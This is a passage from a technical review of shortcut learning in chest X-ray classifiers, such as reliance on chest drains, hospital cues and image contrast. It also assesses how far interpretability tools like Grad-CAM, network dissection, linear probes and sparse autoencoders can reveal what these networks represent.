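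Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the films from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The films therefore contained information about the hospital, but the pneumonia detectors might not have used it. To test whether the detectors did, the researchers drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled films and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on pooled films and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance had a similar effect. This pattern is hard to explain unless the detectors used some cue to the hospital.

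The detector trained on both hospitals still had the highest AUROC in Indiana, so it must have learned something that carried over. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the differences there are uncertain. Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish inpatient films from emergency department films. The researchers only later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency films had inverted colours.

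Changing the network's design does not seem to help much. Pedersen and colleagues note that Rafferty and Rajan found no design that stayed consistently robust when moved between datasets. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*, average F1 scores fell by as much as 0.19 when the researchers repeated their experiment on a second hospital's data. That hospital used a different standard for diagnosing pneumonia, so harder labels could explain part of the fall.

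### COVID-19, contrast and knees

Many developers of COVID-19 detectors took their positive films from one source and their negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive films from publications and websites and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Its performance fell by half on films from other hospitals. A second detector, trained on positive and negative films from the same region of Spain, also did well on its own test films but badly on films from elsewhere.

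DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted as positive only those films on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They ran this check because some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, which might have made the test films harder to classify.

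*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* gives an extreme example. Its researchers trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from normal films, then tested it with normal films from a new source. The network detected 96% of the COVID-19 cases but identified none of the normal patients as normal. When the researchers swapped the two sources of normal films, it identified 1% of the normal patients correctly. The network may have learned to recognize the first source of normal films and to label everything else COVID-19.

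Cropping a film to the lungs removes cues elsewhere in the image but leaves its contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its software. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) devised a test for these cues in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They took 46,894 normal films from MIMIC-CXR and altered the contrast of half. A network trained to recognize the altered films could learn only about contrast, because none of the films showed disease. They trained other networks on sharpness in the same way.

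Zhang and colleagues then applied these networks to COVID-19 datasets. If a network can separate positive films from negative ones using only contrast, contrast is a possible shortcut in that dataset. In COVIDx, a public collection, the contrast network had an AUROC of 0.81 and the sharpness network 0.84. In three other datasets, both networks had AUROCs close to 0.5.

A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test films and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other datasets. Another was trained on films from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same months. It scored 0.78 on its own films and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. The COVIDx classifier's perfect score was therefore a warning sign. We can't tell from these results how much of its failure came from contrast and sharpness, because the datasets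 differ in other ways too.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee radiographs to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, labels that should be impossible to read from an image. The AUROCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. If the label had been a plausible disease, a score of 0.73 might have been mistaken for evidence of a new radiographic sign. The researchers linked the predictions to other variables that the networks could recognize, such as the clinic where the radiograph was taken. They also found that preprocessing the images was not enough to remove these cues.

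### What failure and success can show

In all of these cases the classifier relied at least partly on something other than the disease. That is a reason to distrust its scores, but the classifier may also have an explicit model of the disease. Suppose a network has one activation that is 1 when the lung edge has moved and another that is 1 when there is a drain. Each is 0 otherwise. The network's score for pneumothorax is $z = 3 \times \text{drain} + 1 \times \text{edge} - 2$.

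| Film | Drain | Edge | $z$ | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with drain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Pneumothorax without drain | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Drain only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this network misses every untreated pneumothorax even though it detects the lung edge perfectly. In Li and colleagues' collection, where 11% of the negative films show a drain, its AUROC would be 1 for cases with a drain and 0.89 for cases without one. The network represents the disease but gives it too little weight, and developers might be able to fix it by changing two numbers.

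A fairer comparison uses only films without drains, both positive and negative. The imaginary network separates these perfectly, whereas a network that relied on the drain alone would perform at chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that CheXNet had an AUROC of 0.77 for untreated cases. It would have scored 0.5 or less if it had used only the drain, so it must have used some other information, though this could be another incidental cue rather than the lung edge.

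A network might also have an explicit model of the drain itself. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, tested a commercial classifier from Annalise.ai, where several of them worked. It detected central lines, breathing tubes and feeding tubes with AUROCs above 0.99. They did not test chest drains, and accurate outputs do not show that a separate internal state represents each device. But the result makes it plausible that networks can represent thin tubes well. If so, a classifier that relies on a shortcut could have an explicit model of the wrong object.

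Some errors are slight evidence that a network has a model of the disease. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists skin folds among the common causes of false alarms. A skin fold produces a line that can resemble the edge of a lung, so a network that confuses the two is probably responding to roughly the right kind of line.

Success at a new hospital is equally ambiguous, because some shortcuts work at other hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the beam entered from the front or the back, on films from other hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, a detector can score better at both by recognizing men. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about drains, which hospitals generally use to treat pneumothorax. The steady scores of the classifier trained at Henry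 Ford make a shortcut tied to that hospital unlikely, but they do not show whether the classifier has an explicit model of the lungs.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Because scores leave so much open, many researchers turn to heat maps. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced one of the most widely used methods, Grad-CAM, in 2017. It takes some numbers from inside the network, but the result is a picture that people compare with the film. For a classifier like CheXNet, it works as follows:

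1. Run the film through the network and keep the stack of small grids from the last convolutional layer. For a 224-pixel image, there is one 7-by-7 grid $A^k$ for each feature $k$.
2. For each feature, calculate how much the score $z$ for the chosen label would change if the activation at each position rose slightly. Average these values over the 49 positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight, add up the grids and replace negative totals with zero.
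4. Enlarge the resulting 7-by-7 grid to the size of the film and colour it.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

CheXNet averages each grid and then takes a weighted sum, so $\alpha_k$ is the label's weight $w_k$ divided by 49. The example below omits this division because dividing every weight by the same number does not change the pattern.

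A simple example is a network with two features and four positions. The first feature has activations 4, 1, 0 and 0 and a weight of 0.9. The second has activations 0, 0, 0 and 5 and a weight of −0.8. The weighted totals at the four positions are 3.6, 0.9, 0 and −4.0, and the last becomes zero on the map. The two features contribute about 1.1 and −1.0 to the score, so they almost cancel, but the map shows a bright patch at the first position and no sign of the evidence against the label.

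Step 3 also discards information about which features produced each value. The 3.6 at the first position could come from a lung-edge feature with activation 4 and weight 0.9, or from a drain feature with activation 6 and weight 0.6. Drains lie in the same space as the trapped air, so a network that relies on lung edges and one that relies on drains could produce the same map. Likewise, a bright patch over the heart could come from a classifier that measures the heart's width or one that responds to a pacemaker wire. The map is also coarse, since each of its 49 cells covers a seventh of the film's width and height.

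### Do the maps describe the network?

A map can also mislead about location. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and draws new maps. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. Either change destroys what the network had learned about the true labels, so a map that still looks the same must mostly reflect the image itself, such as its sharp edges. Some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, failed. Grad-CAM passed, so its maps do depend on the network's weights, but they may still describe the network's reasons incorrectly.

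Arun and colleagues applied similar tests to radiographs in a 2021 paper in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. They tested eight methods for sensitivity to random weights, consistency between networks trained for the same task, and agreement with radiologists' outlines of pneumothorax and pneumonia. Every method failed at least one test. On pneumothorax, the best method scored 0.224 on a measure of overlap with the outlines, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to draw them.

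In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

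When a heat map agrees poorly with a radiologist's outline, the method may be misrepresenting the network, or it may be correctly showing that the network relied on something outside the outline. If CheXNet detects a pneumothorax from the chest drain, an accurate map should highlight the drain and miss most of the lung edge. The randomization tests avoid this ambiguity because they compare a map with another map of the same film, but they can only rule methods out.

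### Training the map, and comparing maps in bulk

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, note that a classifier can depend too heavily on one cue even when its heat map looks reasonable. Their training method adds a penalty when more of the heat map falls outside the lungs than inside. It also blurs the lungs, shuffles them in tiles or halves their brightness, and penalizes the network if one of these changes affects the score much more than the others. With this training, the F1 score of a DenseNet-121, the network design used in CheXNet, rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

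The higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning. The films, including those used for testing, come from a single collection that combines many sources, an arrangement DeGrave and colleagues warned about. The researchers also added flipped, rotated, blurred or brightened copies to the smaller classes to bring every class to 5,000 films. Viral pneumonia had 1,345 original films, so nearly three quarters of its final set were altered copies, while the normal class had none. A network could therefore have learned that a blurred film is more likely to show viral pneumonia. Penalizing maps that fall outside the lungs also makes them less useful as a check, since the penalty is then part of the reason a map falls over the lungs.

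Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare maps over a whole dataset instead of judging them one at a time. Their method, OSCAR, is meant for shortcuts that people cannot see. In the main chest-film experiment, the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex and the label was pleural effusion. They trained three networks on CheXpert films:

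- The test network learned to detect effusion from 10,000 films in which 99.5% of the patients with an effusion were women and 99.5% of those without were men.
- The baseline network learned the same task from films with equal numbers in all four groups.
- The third network learned to recognize the patient's sex.

For each network, the researchers drew Grad-CAM maps of 1,000 test films, divided every map into blocks and ranked the blocks by brightness. They then took each block's median rank across the films, which gave one ranking per network. They removed from the test network's ranking whatever the baseline ranking could predict, did the same for the sex network, and correlated the remainders. A high correlation means that the test network relies more than the baseline does on the regions that matter for recognizing sex.

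The correlations were between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet-50 and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another convolutional design. They fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced, which should happen if the method detects the shortcut. The baseline network carried almost as much decodable information about sex as the test network, so the method seems to measure something other than what the network encodes.

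The region maps for the chest films were diffuse, however. When the researchers reduced the influence of the suspect regions, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose only from 26% to 30% in ResNet-50 and fell slightly in the other design. The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% on photographs of faces, where the cues to sex are more local.

OSCAR also requires researchers to name the suspected attribute in advance and to have enough films to train a balanced baseline. Its significance test shuffles the blocks as if they were independent, but neighbouring blocks come from the same coarse, enlarged grid, so the p-values are probably too small. Like any comparison of locations, OSCAR cannot show that two networks responded to the same thing in a region.

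### Checking for gross errors

Despite these objections, heat maps can help researchers choose what to test, though the evidence has to come from the test itself. Zech and colleagues' maps were bright over a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark the patient's left or right. DeGrave and colleagues' maps were bright over similar markers and over arrows drawn on the published images. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped markers between films and found that the scores changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

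A bright patch over a token on a heat map is a strong reason to suspect a shortcut, because no disease appears there, but a patch over the lung is much weaker evidence against one, since a drain, the contrast of the image and a real infection can all produce it. Zech and colleagues found that, on average, 36 of the 49 positions on an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. When a shortcut is present almost everywhere in the image, there is no misplaced bright patch for a radiologist to notice.

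## Readouts: whether anatomy and findings can be decoded

A heat map marks a place on the radiograph but doesn't identify what the network detected there. To find out, researchers record the network's activations and check which ones correlate with an enlarged heart, a chest drain or a patch of infected lung. They have decoded many findings and devices from networks that read chest radiographs, but have looked much less often for anatomy itself, such as the width of the heart.

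### Network dissection

Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection in 2017, for networks trained on ordinary photographs. The method takes one feature of a convolutional layer at a time and compares the area where it responds with an area that someone has outlined on the image. Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, applied it to chest films as follows:

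1. Run the annotated films through the network and record the feature's grid of activations for each film.
2. Choose a threshold that the feature exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the films.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the annotation and mark the positions above the threshold. The marked area is the feature's mask, $M_k$.
4. Take the films that show a concept $c$, with outlines $L_c$. Divide the total area where mask and outline overlap by the total area that either covers.

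$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The feature counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, is above 0.04.

The minimum ratio has to be low because step 2 keeps the masks small. A 224 × 224-pixel film has 50,176 pixels, so a feature that is equally active on every film has a mask of about 251 pixels. If the box around an enlarged heart covers 5,000 pixels, the mask can cover at most a twentieth of it, for a ratio of 251/5,000, or 0.05. Such a feature would count as a cardiomegaly detector even though it responds just as strongly to normal hearts. Step 4 does not check for this because it leaves out films without the finding, so some "cardiomegaly detectors" may simply detect hearts.

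### Findings in a network trained on severity scores

Khakzar and colleagues dissected several copies of DenseNet-121, using outlines of diseases, parts of the lungs and medical devices. A classifier trained on CheXpert labels had 65 detectors. Giving more weight to the rarer positive labels during training raised the number to 100, but improved neither the AUROC nor the F1 score. Two classifiers that perform about equally well can therefore differ a good deal internally, at least by this count.

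They also tested whether a network would develop detectors for findings that no label had named. They used BrixIA, a collection of films from COVID-19 patients with a severity score of 0 to 3 for each of six lung regions. Some networks learned to predict the six scores and others only the total. One finding they looked for was consolidation, in which fluid or other material replaces the air in part of the lung.

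Networks that started with weights from ordinary photographs had few detectors, especially if they learned only the total score. Networks that started as CheXpert classifiers had many more, but CheXpert's labels include consolidation, so these networks had not learned from severity alone.

The better evidence comes from two networks that Khakzar and colleagues followed during training on the regional scores, one from each starting point. The number of detectors rose above its starting level in both networks. Detectors for consolidation and for ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch in the lung, became more common, while detectors for the left lung became rarer. Training on severity scores therefore seems to produce some detectors for findings. The decline in left-lung detectors is weak evidence that a network can improve at its task while its representation of anatomy becomes less explicit, although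 the counts depend on the thresholds.

Another set of networks learned only to separate healthy films from unhealthy ones. Without extra weight on the rarer label, most of their detectors were for an enlarged heart or the heart and central chest. Adding that weight also produced many detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

Dissection examines features one at a time, so it will miss a concept spread over many neurons if no single feature tracks it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also review evidence that single neurons often respond to several kinds of thing, so a neuron that detects consolidation may detect other things too.

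### Linear probes

A linear probe can find such a concept because its score is a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations for one film.

The researcher keeps the network's own weights fixed ("frozen") and computes $h$ for films on which the concept is labelled as present or absent. An algorithm then fits $w$ and $b$ so that $s$ is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The researcher tests the probe on films of other patients. With two activations, for example, the fit might give $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A film with activations (2, 1) then scores 2, and one with activations (1, 2) scores −1.

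The probe's weights $w$ also define a direction, perpendicular to the boundary between examples with and without the concept. Moving the activations in this direction raises the probe's score fastest. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) calls $w$ a concept activation vector.

Developers routinely use linear probes to compare image encoders. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, tested RAD-DINO, a vision transformer they trained on 838,000 medical images without labels or reports. The table compares it with CLIP, which learned from ordinary images and their captions, and with CheXzero and MRM, which learned from chest films and reports. The first four result columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance equals the share of positive films. The last gives the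 AUROC.

| Encoder | Cardiomegaly | Pleural effusion | Pneumothorax | Chest drain | Pneumonia (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (224 pixels) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| MRM | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

RAD-DINO was trained without labels for chest drains, yet a weighted sum of its activations detects them very well. It does better than other encoders partly because it takes larger input images, which preserve thin lines. A pneumothorax classifier attached to this encoder can therefore easily rely on the drain used to treat a pneumothorax instead of signs of the pneumothorax itself.

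The encoders trained with reports did better on cardiomegaly. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest this is because the heart is large, has clear borders and is well described in reports. The pneumonia column gives a reason to be cautious about high scores in general. CLIP was not designed for radiographs, but a probe on its activations reached 0.84, only five points below the best encoder. A pneumonia probe may rely heavily on brightness and texture that almost any image network preserves.

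### Probing MedCLIP layer by layer

A probe on the final layer shows what is decodable there, but not where in the network it became decodable. Pedersen and colleagues trained 17 linear probes to predict disease from MedCLIP's image encoder, a frozen ResNet-50. They placed one probe after each of the encoder's 16 building blocks and one after the final averaging step.

On NIH films, Pedersen and colleagues' final probe had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.840 among films with a drain and 0.812 among films without one. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in CheXNet. Within each of Pedersen and colleagues' groups, either every film has a drain or none does, so the presence of a drain cannot separate films with pneumothorax from films without it. The AUROC of 0.812 therefore suggests that something besides drains can be decoded, though not necessarily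 the edge of the lung.

Pedersen and colleagues also tracked each probe's confidence, measured as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low for every group until block 13, where the groups separated. It rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for films with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for films without one. Among films without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher if there was a drain. They interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, because in earlier experiments with artificial cues, small, localized cues had emerged in late layers.

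The evidence for that interpretation is weak. Positive and negative films would also separate at block 13 if the probes were detecting the pneumothorax itself, since its edge is as localized as a drain. The confidence measure also ignores direction, so a probability of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.7. Higher confidence on negative films with drains could therefore mean that the drain shifted the probe's output toward pneumothorax, or that the output was further toward no pneumothorax. A more direct test would train separate probes to detect the drain and compare the layers at which the drain and the pneumothorax become decodable.

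That test would need better labels. People had labelled the drains on the positive films, but a neural network had labelled those on the negative ones. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found that three labelled as having no drain did have one. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the totals also look odd, since 46% of the negative test films are labelled as having a drain, compared with 11% in Li and colleagues' collection.

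The PadChest results were even less conclusive. Confidence for pneumothorax rose as early as block 3, which could indicate a cue spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise. But one scanner had only four positive test films, and its images also carried an "R" marker, which is a local cue. The probes were somewhat overconfident on both datasets, but this reflects the probes as much as MedCLIP, because the probes' own weights set the probabilities.

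### Probes of anatomy are rare

These probes all test for diseases or devices. An explicit model of the chest would also need states that represent the organs, and few studies have tested for such states directly.

*Evaluating Vision Language Models (VLMs) for Radiology* (2025) comes closest to a readout of heart size. It predicts the cardiothoracic ratio from three encoders. Predictions from RAD-DINO explained 83% of the variation in the ratio, and those from CheXagent, a chest-film model trained with text, explained 82.5%. Those from BiomedCLIP, which learned from figures in medical articles, explained 65%. The mean squared error for the two better encoders was 0.001, so a typical error was around 0.03. That is accurate enough to distinguish a very large heart from a small one, but a ratio at the cut-off of 0.50 could easily be predicted as 0.47 or 0.53.

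What this result shows about the encoders depends on how the prediction was made. If it was a weighted sum of frozen activations, that would be good evidence that heart size can be read from them by a simple method. If the encoder's weights also changed, the training might have created the measurement. In either case the target was the ratio, so a good prediction does not show that the encoder has separate states for the heart and the chest, because the summing system described earlier would also predict the ratio fairly well.

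Segmentation gives some evidence about the position of organs. A second network, called a decoder head, uses the encoder's activations to label each part of the film. *AnyCXR* (2025) reports Dice scores for RAD-DINO, where 1 means the predicted and true areas coincide. On real frontal films, the scores were 0.88 for the heart and vessels and 0.91 for the lungs. Scores for ribs were lower, at 0.75 on simulated frontal films and 0.62 on simulated side views.

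*RadJEPA* (2026) sets a more specific task, training decoder heads on a frozen encoder to find the left and right lungs, six lung zones and 20 individually numbered ribs. The training procedure mirrors some films at random, except in the lung tasks, where mirroring would make the left and right labels wrong. CheXNet's developers did mirror their films, and it would be useful to know whether a probe could still tell left from right in CheXNet.

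A decoder head can have many adjustable weights, so it is a less strict test than a linear probe. An encoder's activations also come in a grid that matches the layout of the radiograph, so the head only has to identify which cells look like heart.

Some researchers build anatomy into the training instead. *SAM* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to give each pixel a vector that describes its location in the body. With one labelled example, it located landmarks on two X-ray datasets better than networks trained on 50. *ACE* (2025) trains an encoder so that the vector for a whole region, such as the left lung, equals the sum of the vectors for its parts, in this case the two lobes. It then tests whether the same body part gets similar vectors in different patients. *Lamps* (2025) runs similar tests on another chest-film network trained to learn anatomy. These networks are good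 evidence that activations can have a structure like the body's, but they are not diagnostic classifiers, and a classifier's loss does not require this structure.

Encoding anatomy may not help with diagnosis either. In *DALE-CT*, Damron, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) studied encoders that read chest CT scans one slice at a time. They trained one encoder to give similar activations to slices from the same 12 mm slab of the body. They could then recover the head-to-foot order of the slices from its frozen activations, although it had never received their positions. An otherwise identical encoder, trained on isolated slices, did not develop this structure. Disease classification was equally accurate with both encoders. The classifiers evidently did not need the structure to reach that accuracy, though they may have used it when it was available.

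The size of a finding also seems to affect how well it can be decoded. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) looked for concept directions in a network trained to compress and reconstruct chest films. The method worked well for cardiomegaly but less well for atelectasis, which often affects a smaller area. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) makes a similar claim about small lesions. Such a loss is plausible for any encoder that averages over the film, because a lesion that affects only one of 49 positions changes the average by a 49th of the amount it changes that position.

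### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own dictionary of directions $d_j$ and rewrites each film's activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$f = \max(0,\ W h + c), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

The matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ are also learned, and $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on this film. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

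$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations using thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to correspond to a recognizable concept.

The penalty also makes training favour understating the features. The earlier layer has two activations and three directions, 120 degrees apart, for an enlarged heart, an effusion and a pacemaker. A film with an enlarged heart and an effusion has activations (0.5, 0.87), and the correct description is one unit of each feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this description has no error and a penalty of 0.2. Using 0.9 of each leaves an error of 0.01 but lowers the penalty to 0.18, for a smaller total of 0.19. If a film shows all three, its activations are zero, so no autoencoder can recover the features.

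In *An X-ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues used an autoencoder that reduces this understatement by calculating separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Their aim was to write reports from RAD-DINO's features. Their examples include features for a curved spine, effusions on one side and pacemakers. Later work, such as the interpretable chest-film classifier *CXR-LanIC* (2025), draws on the same method. In *MedSAE* (2025), Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues decomposed MedCLIP, the encoder that Pedersen and colleagues probed. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest films. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues worked with CT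 and MRI.

| Study | Network | Input | Features in dictionary | Basis for feature names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | RAD-DINO, an image encoder | Chest radiographs | 49,152 | Radiologists' reports |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP, an image encoder | Chest radiographs | 8,192 | Films |
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2, a report writer | Chest radiographs and text | 16,384 | Text |
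| Wesp and colleagues | BiomedParse and DINOv3, image encoders | CT and MRI slices | 8,192 for each encoder | Images and patient data |

None of these networks is a classifier with a fixed list of labels. The two studies of chest-film encoders are the most relevant, because a classifier has a similar component. Abdulaal and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a chest film from RAD-DINO's activations, then raised or lowered one feature and redrew the film. Raising the cardiomegaly feature enlarged the heart, and changing the pacemaker feature could add or remove a pacemaker. This is good evidence that the two features encode how an enlarged heart and a pacemaker look on a film, but it does not show that a diagnostic classifier would use them.

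### How features get their names

A dictionary feature is at first identified only by a number, such as 283. To name it, researchers collect the films that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the films have in common. They can then test the name by asking a model to use it to predict which new examples will activate the feature.

Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images, for both steps. They found 21 distinct names that predicted an autoencoder feature's activity with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but only two for MedCLIP's original activations. This comparison favors the autoencoder, which has 16 times as many features as MedCLIP has activations. But they also report that a larger share of the autoencoder's features had accurate names, and that accuracy fell when they shuffled the names.

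Several of the 21 names combine a disease with equipment. One combines lung disease with central lines. Feature 283 is named "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place" (subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin). This feature might represent the tubes, the air or the general look of a very sick patient, and the naming test cannot distinguish these because they occur in the same films. If a classifier used feature 283, a doctor who saw only the word "pneumothorax" would not know that the classifier might be relying on the tubes.

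Abdulaal and colleagues named features by having a language model read the radiologists' reports for the films that activated each feature most strongly, so a feature could only be named for something radiologists had written down. Bouzid and colleagues named features from a middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model. Their data averaged about 219 positions per study, of which at most three were image positions (one per film), so nearly 99% of the data was text. Some of that text was the radiologist's own findings, so a feature that responds to chest drains may be responding to the words rather than to anything in the image.

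Bouzid and colleagues tested nearly all of the features. Only 288 of 16,384 (1.8%) had a name that scored above 0.75 on the F1 measure. For 46%, the name scored below 0.5, no better than guessing. The highest-scoring names included the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and the use of the word "however" (0.93). Many of the poor names were vague, and 17 features were described as comparing current and earlier images. Features with no good name might still represent something definite, because the model that named them was given no images.

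The test can also be too easy. Wesp and colleagues asked a model to choose the correct name for a feature from five candidates. It succeeded for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. But these were each encoder's 100 most coherent features, and the wrong candidates were random names from the same dictionary. Choosing between a CT of the abdomen and an MRI of the head requires much less precision than choosing between an enlarged heart and a normal one. The images also contained no disease, and no radiologist checked the names.

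### Steering MAIRA-2

A good name should also predict what happens when someone changes the feature. Bouzid and colleagues tested this by steering, replacing the activations $h$ at every position in the text with $h + \alpha d_j$, where $\alpha$ was 10 to strengthen a feature or −10 to weaken it. Another language model then compared the steered report with the original.

Steering the best-performing feature changed only its target in 11.3% of the reports. More often, steering changed something else, and in about 35% of cases across all features it changed nothing. Strengthening a feature for pleural effusion added a small left effusion to one report, along with a possible atelectasis, which often accompanies an effusion. Steering a feature named for telephoning urgent results to a doctor added a pneumothorax and an effusion to another report but did not add any mention of a call.

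Some of the steering failures may be artefacts, since adding an effusion to a report that already describes one should change nothing. The names could also be wrong, the directions could mix several concepts, or MAIRA-2 could encode the concepts in a way that a single direction does not capture. The steered features were among those with the most accurate names, so an accurate name is a poor guide to what a feature does. The results apply only loosely to classifiers, because the steered model was a language model writing text.

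### Did the probe do the work?

The main objection to probing is that a probe may learn to compute the concept instead of reading it from the layer. Suppose a researcher uses a large neural network as the probe instead of a weighted sum. If the layer retains enough of the original image, this network might find the heart's edges and measure the distance between them. The probe would then succeed even if the network being studied had never measured that distance. In the extreme case, CheXNet could be considered a very good probe of raw pixels, although it computes the findings itself.

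Even a linear probe can overfit. A probe on 2,048 activations has 2,049 parameters, so it can generally fit any labels on 2,049 films, even random ones. Its score on the films used for fitting therefore means little, and researchers have to test it on other patients.

A control task measures how much a probe can learn without help from the network. For radiographs, a researcher could give each patient a random label, train the probe on some of the patient's films and test it on the rest. No real concept matches these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing patients. Suppose a linear probe is right on 82% of films for cardiomegaly and 53% for the random labels, while a larger probe gets 88% and 79%. The linear probe gives better evidence about the network because its scores differ by 29 points, compared with 9 for the larger probe. Renzulli and colleagues used shuffled names as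 a related check.

Researchers can also limit the probe to a weighted sum and penalize large weights, as *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* does, choosing the size of the penalty by cross-validation on the training films. A stricter limit makes success more convincing but failure harder to interpret, since the network may store the concept in a form that a weighted sum can't decode.

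Wesp and colleagues also applied this readout to an untrained network by giving BiomedParse random weights and training autoencoders on its activations. Classifiers that identified anatomy from the autoencoders' features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for the original activations of the trained encoders, so most of the readable anatomy came from training. The untrained network still beat chance, presumably because random filters preserve some of the image. Some of the autoencoders also reconstructed its activations very well, explaining up to 91.5% of the variation, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

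But an untrained network is easy to outperform. An encoder trained on other images is harder to outperform, as CLIP's pneumonia result shows. Damron and colleagues made an even better comparison, because their two encoders differed only in how training sampled the slices. The same readout recovered the slice order from one encoder but not the other, so the readout cannot have created that order.

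None of these controls separates concepts that occur together. Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, which Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem. A linear probe for cardiomegaly could pass every control by detecting pacemakers, which training did make decodable. The remedy is to choose films that show only one of the two, such as enlarged hearts without pacemakers and normal hearts with them. This requires careful labelling, which the drains in Pedersen and colleagues' study lacked.

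### Which tests a readout can settle

If a probe succeeds on new patients, on films chosen to rule out correlated cues, the concept is decodable. If the probe is also linear and clearly beats the same probe on raw pixels and on an untrained network, a simple readout is enough to decode the concept. Drains and several findings probably meet both standards in the better image encoders. Heart size may meet them too, but there is less evidence for it.

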